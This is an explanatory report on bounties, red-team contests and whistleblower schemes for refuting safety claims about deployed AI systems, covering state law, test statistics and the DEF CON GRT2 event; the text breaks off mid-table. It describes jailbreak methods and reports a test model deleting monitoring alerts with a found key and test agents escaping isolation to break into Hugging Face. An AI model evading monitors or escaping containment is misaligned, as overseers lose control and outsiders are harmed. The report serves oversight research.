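# Paying Outsiders to Find Failures in the Safety Claims of Deployed AI Systems

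## Safety claims, and four ways to pay people who disprove them

A company that releases an AI system usually tells the public what the system will not do and how the company protects it. It may say that its chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons, that a filter stops requests for malware, or that staff investigate suspicious accounts. A *safety claim* is a statement of this kind that other people rely on. *Safeguards* are the measures meant to make the claim true, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. The *operator* is the company that runs the system and makes the claim.

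Some safety claims are false from the start and others become false later. The operator holds most of the evidence and has little reason to disclose it. One remedy is to pay other people to look for failures. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of money for each accepted report of a fault. A *red-team prize* is money for success in a time-limited contest to make a system fail. A *whistleblower award* is money that a public authority pays for information leading to a penalty, usually a share of that penalty. In a *qui tam suit*, a private person, the *relator*, sues on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered. A *finder* is anyone who can earn money in one of these ways and whom the operator did not assign to look. Employees who report to an authority count as finders.

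### Where the claims are, and which ones bind

Operators make safety claims in system cards, safety frameworks, advertising and government contracts. A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it promises once a model develops them. Government contracts matter because a company that deceives a government customer to get paid can be sued under the False Claims Act, the main American statute for qui tam suits.

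OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released on 5 February with a model for writing software, makes some claims that are much easier to check than others. It says that the model by default runs commands in a sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) without network access, that a first filter picks out more than 90% of text about cybersecurity and passes it to a second, and that the cybersecurity safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A user could check the claim about network access in an afternoon, but could hardly check the one about severe harm at all.

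California was the first state to make some of these statements binding. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest tier covers companies that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires such a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a report on its risk assessments, which can be a system card. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, unless the statement was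 reasonable and in good faith. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that tier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold. The state's Attorney General may sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden statement. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an earlier version had limits ten times as high.

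Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to keep a framework and undergo audits start a year later, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act requires annual independent audits, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The penalties match New York's. Latham & Watkins notes that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, and Greenberg Traurig adds that private persons have no right to sue under it. A finder who catches an operator breaking its framework in Illinois can therefore inform the Attorney General but cannot sue the company under the act.

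All three laws do not cover much of what companies promise. They deal with catastrophic risk, which in California means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company may also rewrite its framework, and California requires only that it publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Claims about everyday harms fall under older consumer law. For example, the Florida Attorney General's Office used the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while it concealed serious risks, as Fortune (2026) reported.

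### How a true claim becomes false

A safeguard that works less well than the operator claims is a *degraded safeguard*. It can get that way without anyone intending it.

Updates are one cause, because a company tests a particular version of a model behind a particular version of a filter and then changes both. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reported how often four of its models refused, or only partly answered, one set of biology questions. The rate was 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 30% for GPT-5.2-Thinking, 6% for the older GPT-5.1-Codex and 8.3% for the new model. The questions measure knowledge, and a model need not refuse them, so these are not failure rates. But they show how much refusal rates can vary between closely related models, since the two GPT-5.2 models differ by a factor of 300. The filter changed too. OpenAI's testers attacked it while it guarded earlier models, and OpenAI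 changed its configuration several times during the tests. The company expected that newer models would probably not change the results much.

Misconfiguration is harder to see from outside. An engineer may forget to connect a working filter to a new product, or a log file may expose a password that unlocks the monitoring system. Something close to the second case happened when OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex in a simulated company network. The model's first break-in attempts set off too many alerts. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that collected the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI had left the key there by accident, and removed the weakness after the model exploited it. No customer depended on the test network, but operators of real products can make the same kind of mistake.

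The third cause is that somebody invents a new attack and others copy it, which can happen even if the operator changes nothing. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers what it should refuse, and a *universal jailbreak* works on nearly any request in a forbidden field. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the second filter and submitted 21 candidates. Six worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked partially. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak that fitted in a single message. With up to 200 tries allowed, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

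OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that the other safeguards provided enough defense in depth, and it promised to fix the gaps. It also conceded that people might find more universal jailbreaks after release. It listed its bug bounty as one way it expected to find and fix those that became public, so its case for the model's safety depends partly on finders.

### Why the operator may not notice, or tell

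A successful attack can look much like ordinary work to an automated monitor, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals ask similar questions. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's second filter missed about 22% of the user prompts and 11% of the model responses it should have caught. Only 24% of the responses it flagged belonged in the forbidden categories. OpenAI had tuned the filter to catch as much as possible and accepted the false alarms, which it acknowledged can delay the discovery of malicious users.

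Even a large failure can go unnoticed for a while. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. A letter to OpenAI from several states, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites a Reuters report in which sources said that the company had not noticed. The models were being tested and had not been released, so the case is only partly comparable to a degraded safeguard in ChatGPT. But outsiders still depended on the measure that failed, which was isolation from the internet.

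Once an operator does notice, the law often lets it keep quiet. Kodama and Chen list the incidents that a company must report under SB 53:

- death or injury from loss of control over a model;
- a catastrophic risk that comes to pass;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls.

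A filter that stopped working last week but that nobody has yet exploited fits none of these. The company doesn't have to include it in a new public report either, because a report is required only when a company deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, and the company's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials judged even the Hugging Face break-in to be below the law's reporting threshold.

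The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the affair on 16 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If both numbers are right, more than 50 incidents came to light only because of the state's investigation.

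*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the idea behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. Checking requires someone who knows where to look, and the payment schemes are meant to pay for that knowledge.

### The four schemes compared

The table gives the usual form of each scheme. *Triage* is the first sorting of reports into real, trivial, duplicate and false. The last two columns describe American schemes that lawmakers wrote for finance and public spending.

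| | Bug bounty | Red-team prize | Whistleblower award | Qui tam suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The operator | The contest's sponsor: an operator, a public body or a charity | A public authority, usually out of penalties | The defendant, through the sum that the government recovers |
| **Who may claim** | Anyone who accepts the rules, or only approved applicants | Registered entrants | People with original information, mostly insiders | A private person who files the suit, often an insider |
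| **What the finder must show** | A fault within the bounty's scope that the operator can reproduce | A success under the contest's rules, before it closes | Information that leads to a penalty | That the defendant knowingly made a false claim involving government money |
| **When the money comes** | After triage and acceptance | After the judging | After the penalty, often years later | After a settlement or judgment, often years later |
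| **What happens to the information** | It goes to the operator, often under a non-disclosure agreement | It goes to the organiser, who may publish results | It goes to the authority in confidence, and may come out if a case follows | It goes to the government under seal, and becomes public when the court lifts the seal |

Bounty rules can exclude both findings and researchers. According to the essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's main safety bounty requires a fault to recur at least half the time, while its bounty for biological risks, like Anthropic's, admits only approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The author objects to the 50% rule because an attacker may need a jailbreak to work only once. The objection is right about the danger, but an operator also needs some way to tell a real weakness from a fluke.

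The schemes also uncover different kinds of failure, because the finders have access to different information. A bounty hunter sees only how the system behaves. They can show that a model answers a forbidden question, and repeat the test after every update, but they can't show whether anyone reads the alerts that the test should have set off, or whether managers knew of the weakness when they approved the release. Whistleblowers are mostly insiders, and can know both. For example, OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card as a public summary of an internal report with further details. If the two documents disagreed, only someone who had read the internal one could report it.

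Outsiders can find some failures without attacking a system or having an inside source. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the release. The central evidence was public, but company bounties pay for faults in systems and offer nothing for comparing two documents.

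The group argued that the framework required special safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity ability, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. Misalignment here means that a model deceives its overseers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The system card supports part of this argument. In it, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of models in internal use works after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards against such risks.

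In its defence, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended to require the safeguards only when a model has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, and told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". But it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

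OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company published it in the document that announced the model, which is late for a rule that should have governed the decision. Good faith may not settle the matter either, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements, and the Public.Law text has no such exception for the separate duty to comply with one's framework. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

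## Stating a safety claim so that it can be shown false

OpenAI and the Midas Project could argue over GPT-5.3-Codex because the disputed rule could be read two ways. Claims about how a model behaves have another problem that clear wording alone doesn't solve. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request ten times and answer it the eleventh. Operators know this and rarely promise perfection, so a finder who reports one bad answer has usually shown something the operator already concedes.

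McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) point out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a model which refuses 99% of prompts for toxic content will still produce billions of toxic outputs. If each output were treated as a separate fault, the operator might have to report billions of prompts that share a single cause.

### How many failures refute a claimed rate

Suppose an operator claims that a filter fails on 1% of the requests it should stop. If the rate is exactly 1%, a finder who makes 100 tries will see one failure on average and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, so a single failure is consistent with the claim.

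At the claimed failure rate of 1%, 200 tries would produce two failures on average. Chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven, five or more about one in twenty, and eight or more about one in a thousand. A finder with eight failures in 200 tries therefore has strong evidence that the true rate is above 1%, but much weaker evidence of how far above. The observed rate is 4%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%.

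These odds assume that the finder settled on 200 tries beforehand, but most finders keep going while the results look promising and stop when they have something to report. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who recalculates the odds after every try, and stops at the first impressive result, will eventually appear to refute any claim, including a true one.

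One way to test a safety claim is to treat the test as a series of bets. The finder starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim on every try, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the finder has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, and at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching $1,000, no matter when the finder stops.

In the example, a finder might bet that the filter fails 4% of the time. Each failure then multiplies the stake by 4 (0.04 divided by 0.01), and each correct refusal multiplies it by about 0.97 (0.96 divided by 0.99). Eight failures and 192 refusals turn the dollar into about $178. That would meet a standard of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. Because the finder can stop at any time, the same 200 results are weaker evidence than they would have been if the finder had fixed the number in advance.

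Someone also has to judge which answers are failures, and when the claimed failure rate is small, errors in judging can exceed it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the measured failure rate as the true rate times the share of real failures that the judge catches, plus the rate of good answers times the share of those that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose a filter is claimed to fail on 1% of requests and does, and an automated judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of the good answers. The measured rate is then almost 3%, so the finder appears to have refuted a true claim because of the judge's errors.

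### Which requests the claim covers

This arithmetic requires the 200 requests to be a random sample of the requests the claim is about. Finders instead choose the prompts most likely to make the filter fail, so eight failures among 200 of their prompts don't show that it fails on more than 1% of what users send.

To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, a tester needs realistic conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that simulated everyday conversations predicted a model's later rate of misbehaviour better than adversarially selected ones. The simulations also worked when they started from public collections of chats, which helps finders, who can't see an operator's logs.

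Random sampling can even support a modest claim about failures nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a running upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The developer can check the limit after every session and stop once it is low enough. But the limit applies to the expected mix of tasks, so it doesn't cover attackers, who don't draw from that mix.

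A claim about resisting attackers therefore has to describe the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues want it to specify what counts as success, which forbidden requests are at issue, and what resources the attacker has. The number of tries is especially important, because an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on about 78% of requests with up to 200 tries allowed. If all the requests were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of roughly 0.75% per try would produce that figure, so an operator could truthfully advertise 0.75% while a finder truthfully reported 78%.

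The requests used to test a safety claim must also be ones that the company's policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had written to test models against companies' usage policies. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original researchers had reported a success rate above 80% in that category.

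Zhou and colleagues suggest a form of claim that lets finders search for weaknesses without invalidating the statistics. The operator claims that every group of requests above a certain size, say 5% of all use, meets a stated standard, so a single group that falls below the standard refutes the claim. A finder may test any such group and switch groups as results come in, but must draw requests at random within the group.

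They tried this on a system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the 83% standard they had set. But in the worst of its 28 categories it agreed only 58% of the time, which a claim about the average would have hidden. In a separate simulation, a tester who already knew where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 observations to show that the system was faulty. Testers with weaker strategies often passed a faulty system, so how much a clean result counts depends on how well the system was tested.

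Even this kind of claim doesn't cover most jailbreaks, because disguised requests make up far less than 5% of what people send to a chatbot. An operator that wants to claim resistance to jailbreaks has to do so separately.

### Flaws and vulnerabilities

Software security already has a routine for handling reports from outsiders, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that definition is the same for every product.

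*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts the routine and defines a *flaw* as model behaviour that is unexpected and falls outside the intent and scope its makers have stated. Intent is what the model is for and how well it should work. Scope is where its makers expect it to work, including the weaknesses they already acknowledge. Whether something is a flaw therefore depends on what the operator has published. For example, an output that is a flaw in a guarded chatbot may not be one in a bare model released for others to build on, with no promise of protection.

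One sample claim that a finder could test is that a malware detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones, measured on each customer's accumulated data, for customers with more than 100 devices. A second example, about a spam filter, shows which reports are worth having. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may change nothing. An easy method for getting any email past the filter is valuable to report, because the maker may have to do more than retrain the filter to fix it.

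Some failures are unacceptable even once. If an operator claims that something never happens, one reproducible counterexample shows that the claim is false, and the statistics above are not needed. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex runs commands without network access by default is close to this kind of claim.

Under the proposal, the maker first checks whether the samples show what the finder alleges, then whether the behaviour violates the published intent and scope. It may also reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance because the finder picked unrepresentative examples. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask for the maker's own data and look at material too sensitive to show the finder. Without the panel, the maker could dismiss any report by citing usage data that nobody else can see.

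### Generative Red Team 2

AI Village, a volunteer group, tested the proposal in public in August 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Its contest the year before had rewarded single bad outputs. This time it announced that participants would need a representative dataset, because a company can dismiss any single example as a fluke. It also warned that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides" and invited people to attack the reporting process itself.

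The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a guard model that screens prompts and answers. Staff from the institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation, judged the reports as the "vendor panel". The event combined two of the payment schemes, a contest with a closing time and a fixed bounty for each accepted report.

Participants tested OLMo against its model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and test results. The organisers had written a new card for the event, and *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) calls its claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable". The card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model. One of its numerical claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

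AI Village's *Rubric* graded reports on three points:

- significance: whether the report showed a violation of the model card that called for a change to the card or the model;
- evidence: how the finder had sampled the prompts, what the finder had done to them, and whether there were enough;
- consistency: whether a published test already covered the behaviour, in which case a finder who contradicted it needed stronger proof.

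The platform logged every prompt and output, so participants could not submit the failures and leave out the refusals. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 fund, according to McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the total at $7,850, shared among 48 people, or about one participant in ten.

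#### The rules change overnight

Most of the reports failed the first check. The most common reason was that the finder had shown one more instance of a known kind of failure. After half a day of judging, AI Village announced changes in its *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. It raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a finding that required a change to the model card. It also added a $50 tier for a single prompt that violated the card, so that beginners could still earn something.

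The panel went back through all the reports and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. But participants were mass-producing single jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying the $50 bounty for them. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only if the finder showed a general failure that belonged in the card.

AI Village justified the higher standard with the same arithmetic as above. If a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a finder needs 100 attempts on average to find a failure. Paying $50 for each such failure mostly rewards the finder for trying many times.

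#### Two finders

Dustin Farley, whom McGregor and colleagues call only "the security engineer", was used to reporting faults in websites. The reviewers sent back his report and asked which sentence of the model card he meant to disprove, what failure rate it gave, and what rate he had observed. He hadn't expected these questions, and he recalls in his *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he had to ask the panel what a model card was.

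He won several $50 bounties on the first day and was frustrated when the panel stopped paying for jailbreaks. That night he ran 20 different prompts 25 times each and filed a report. The panel asked for more data. Repeating a prompt shows only how reliably that prompt works, so it takes more prompts to show how far the weakness extends. The next day, staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute helped him learn to use a programming notebook, and he came to regard 100 different prompts as the minimum for a solid case.

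Farley earned $2,350 from two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the early small payments, and that he would not have produced the better evidence if the panel had kept paying for single jailbreaks. They recommend continuing to reward single examples, up to a limit. This is only one person's experience, though, and nobody ran the event under other rules for comparison.

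One of his findings changed the card. The model nominally refused 90% of malicious requests, but the rate fell to between 66% and 72% when users altered their prompts in a certain way. The altered prompts were not a random sample of the requests behind the 90% figure. If they had been, a model with a 90% refusal rate would answer 30 or more out of 100 less than once in a million times. The panel sensibly kept the nominal rate and added a sentence to the card about the conditions under which it drops.

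Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also began with a jailbreak. In an account that CSET published, Shea-Blymyer describes realising on the second day that the target should be the model card. The card didn't mention legal advice, yet the model readily summarised laws that did not exist, and lawyers had already filed court papers containing cases that other chatbots had invented.

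Shea-Blymyer had eight prompts that worked with high probability. The panel wanted 20 and, after receiving them, gave Shea-Blymyer the prize for the best single report. Twenty could be enough because the failure was so frequent. The finding was also more useful than another jailbreak because it showed that the system was unsuitable for a whole category of use, even for people who weren't trying to attack it.

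The outcome shows a weakness in the payment rule, which AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* summarized as paying if the documentation changes. The panel amended the model card so that it no longer appeared to support legal advice, but OLMo continued to give it. McGregor and colleagues expect the disclaimer to prevent harm among responsible users, which is plausible for those who read model cards. An operator can always make a false claim true by narrowing it, and this kind of bounty pays the finder whether the operator narrows the claim or fixes the model.

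#### The guard model that did not guard

While processing the reports, the panel discovered that part of the system was set up wrongly. The organisers expected WildGuard to insert a fixed refusal whenever it detected a harmful prompt. At the event, it instead sent the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. This made the whole system easier to jailbreak.

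That is a simple case of a degraded safeguard in the sense used here. Even if the guard model worked as its makers had measured, the combination would still fall short. The organisers had put the event together in three months, so its setup may not be typical of a commercial product. The finders reported the symptoms, but someone with access to the system had to explain them, because the organisers had not shown the finders how the two models were connected.

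#### What the judges could not settle by counting

The panel often had to decide whether an answer was harmful at all. The same information can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another, and a picture or text that is illegal in one country may be normal in another. The panel consulted legal experts and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. On the second day it stopped accepting reports in languages other than English because the judges struggled to grade them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes judges who worked all weekend and read every report by hand.

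McGregor and colleagues thought even this workload was light for this kind of work, because hackers tend to submit similar reports. They advise an operator that can't judge reports about a particular use of its model to prohibit that use.

### What a payable claim contains

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, concluded in DEF CON Franklin's almanack that public red-teaming of an AI model is not yet possible, because the documents that describe what models should do are too fragmentary. A claim that a stranger could earn money by refuting might read like this:

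> Version 4.1 of our assistant, as offered in our mobile app for programming help, complies with at most 1% of plainly worded requests for malware. To test this, an outside body draws 200 requests at random from a sealed collection and tries each one once, and two people grade the answers. Eight or more failures refute the claim.

The version named in a safety claim has to cover everything around the model, including its standing instructions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its standing instructions include safety rules, than through the programmers' interface without such instructions. A finder who tests only one of these setups can't refute a claim about the other. Users of online models often can't see when the version changes, as Cattell and colleagues note, and nobody can reproduce a fault once the operator has fixed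 it. They propose that operators keep the data behind every accepted report and rerun it periodically, since a later version may bring the fault back.

An operator can define a system's intended use by listing what the system is not for, or by listing what it is for and treating everything else as unsupported. The OLMo card initially allowed all common uses, and exclusions were added as finders showed they were needed. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two approaches is probably best. A list of supported uses narrows what finders can challenge, but the operator then needs evidence for each use listed.

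The threshold must be a number, and the claim must specify the set of requests it applies to. The phrase "high harmless response rates", from Anthropic's summary of its Opus 5 results, can be shown false only if both are given. In the example, the words "plainly worded" exclude jailbreaks. A separate claim could cover jailbreaks and limit the number of attempts an attacker gets.

The test procedure specifies who picks the requests, how often each one runs and who grades the answers. It also determines how many bad filters pass. A filter that fails on 4% of requests has only a slightly better than even chance of producing eight or more failures in 200. With 500 requests and a limit of 14 failures, the test would catch that filter more than nine times in ten, and a filter with a true failure rate of 1% would fail the test less than once in a thousand.

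The standard of proof has to account for how many people test the claim. If 495 participants had each tested a true claim using the 1-in-20 standard common in science, about 25 would have "refuted" it by chance. Even at 1 in 1,000, there would be a roughly 40% chance of at least one false refutation. To avoid paying for chance results, the operator can run the agreed test once more on fresh requests and award the bounty if the new sample also contains too many failures.

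## Reward size and what it makes people look for

Even when a safety claim is precise enough to make clear what would count as a failure, someone has to spend time looking for one. Software companies have paid outsiders to look for bugs through bounty programs for more than a decade, and some of their records show what happened when the size of the rewards changed. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software faults, so applying it to AI safeguards takes some inference.

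### The finder's decision

A finder who is in it for the money should search when:

> chance of finding a fault × chance of being first and accepted × reward > cost of searching

The chance of finding is the probability that the planned work turns up a fault the bounty covers. The second term is the probability that the finder is the first to report that fault and that the adjudicator, the person or panel who decides on payment, accepts the report. The reward is the money plus anything else of value, such as a reputation that leads to a job. The cost is mostly the finder's time, valued at what the finder could earn elsewhere, plus accounts and computing.

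Suppose a finder plans to spend 40 hours attacking a chatbot's filter and could earn $50 an hour doing other work, so the search costs $2,000 in lost pay. They estimate a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and, if they find one, a one-in-three chance that it will be first and accepted. With a $25,000 bounty, the search is worth about $833 on average, so the other work pays better. The operator could make the search worthwhile by offering more than $60,000, or by keeping the bounty at $25,000 and raising a successful finder's chance of payment above 80%, for example with clearer rules and faster repairs. Even at $60,000, the finder would earn nothing 29 times out of 30, so a cautious person would want more.

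In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) use a fuller version of this inequality, in which finders and criminals race to find the same severe faults. A finder's chance of winning depends on how hard they search compared with everyone else, and doubling the effort quadruples its cost. Each new finder lowers the odds for the rest, so people keep joining until the next one would only just cover the cost of taking part.

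In their numerical example, which uses illustrative values, stricter entry rules cut the number of expert finders from about 26 to 9. Each remaining finder's chance of reaching a given fault first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, but their combined chance falls from about 44% to 20%, and criminals get to more of the faults. An operator that opens its bounty only to a few approved people faces the same trade-off, because each of them has a better chance of reaching a fault first but there is less searching overall.

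### Paying only the first reporter

A company needs only one report to fix a fault, so bounties normally pay only the first finder. People therefore compete to be first, and they can do good work and earn nothing.

Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, measured how often this happens on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies. They compared March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. In 2017 and 2018, a little under half of all valid reports earned money. In 2019 and 2021, the share was 36–37%. In 2020, when the pandemic gave many people more free time, many more finders joined and the share fell to 16%. Most of the extra valid reports were duplicates. In the example above, a fall from one in three to one in six would double the reward needed to make the search worthwhile, to $120,000.

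Bugcrowd gives points to people who report a bug that someone else has already reported, and these points improve their chances of an invitation to a private bounty. Duplicate reports can also be useful to an AI operator, because if ten people independently find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers can probably find it too.

Slow repairs make duplicates more likely, because others can keep finding a fault until the company fixes it. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) gives a median resolution time of 52 days for reports in its data from HackerOne, another platform.

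The race to report first also favours speed over thoroughness. A finder with one working jailbreak can report it at once, or spend a week measuring how often it works and risk losing the money to someone less careful. This discourages finders from gathering the evidence needed to refute a claimed failure rate.

Google partly solves this problem in kernelCTF, its bounty for attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The finder breaks into a test system, copies a secret string as proof, and submits it with a hash of the attack code. The hash is a short fingerprint that can later prove the finder had that exact code, without revealing it. The finder then has seven days to report the fault to the kernel's maintainers. An AI bounty could likewise accept a hash of the jailbreak and allow a fixed time for the measurements.

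#### When waiting pays

Some finders may keep a fault secret in the hope of a better price. When the reward is fixed and there are many rivals, paying only the first reporter discourages this, since each day of waiting risks the whole payment and gains nothing. If the reward rises over time, waiting can increase the payment. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a proposal by Ozment in which the reward starts low and grows at a fixed rate until somebody reports. The increase is meant to compensate finders as faults become harder to find.

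Suppose the reward starts at $5,000 and grows by $100 a day, and a finder thinks there is a 1% chance each day that a rival will report the same fault first. Waiting another day adds $100 to the reward but brings a 1% chance of losing it, so the finder should wait until the reward reaches $10,000, on day 50. Attackers may use the fault in the meantime. If the daily risk were 5%, the finder should report immediately.

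Estimates of the risk that someone else will find the same flaw vary widely. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND, a policy institute, which estimated the chance that two parties had found the same vulnerability at under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. On Bugcrowd, where many people search the same targets, more than half of valid reports in 2019 were duplicates. A finder with a rare method is less likely to be beaten to a report, and an operator that hints at higher rewards or a forthcoming contest gives them a reason to wait.

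Other buyers may also offer more. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the broker Crowdfense, which reportedly offered $5–7 million in 2024 for iPhone attacks that Apple did not know about. Such prices are for exclusive, working attacks, which take much more effort than a bounty report.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google increased the payments in its main bounty programme. The maximum for its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier (Tier 3) stayed the same. Researchers with access to Google's records compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after, a sample of more than 900 bugs. They also looked at two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed.

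Bugs received by the main programme rose 37% after the reward increase, from 35.4 a month to 48.3. In the comparison programmes they rose 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5. A rise as large as the main programme's would rarely occur by chance, but the number of bugs might have been growing anyway.

To separate the two, the researchers fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to those after it, and measured the jump between them. Their best estimate was 13 extra bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 28.6, so the data are compatible with no jump. A test for a change in slope was also inconclusive. Neither test was likely to be conclusive, because bugs can take months to find and there were only six months of later data.

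#### Elasticity by kind of bug

The *elasticity* of supply is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. If it is 0.2, doubling the reward brings 20% more bugs. If it is above 1, the number of bugs grows by a larger percentage than the reward. The researchers used the average reward Google actually paid per bug, and calculated elasticities for all bugs and for three overlapping groups of valuable ones. The groups are based on tier, which describes the system containing the bug, severity, which describes the attack, and high merit, which marks reports of exceptional quality.

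| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
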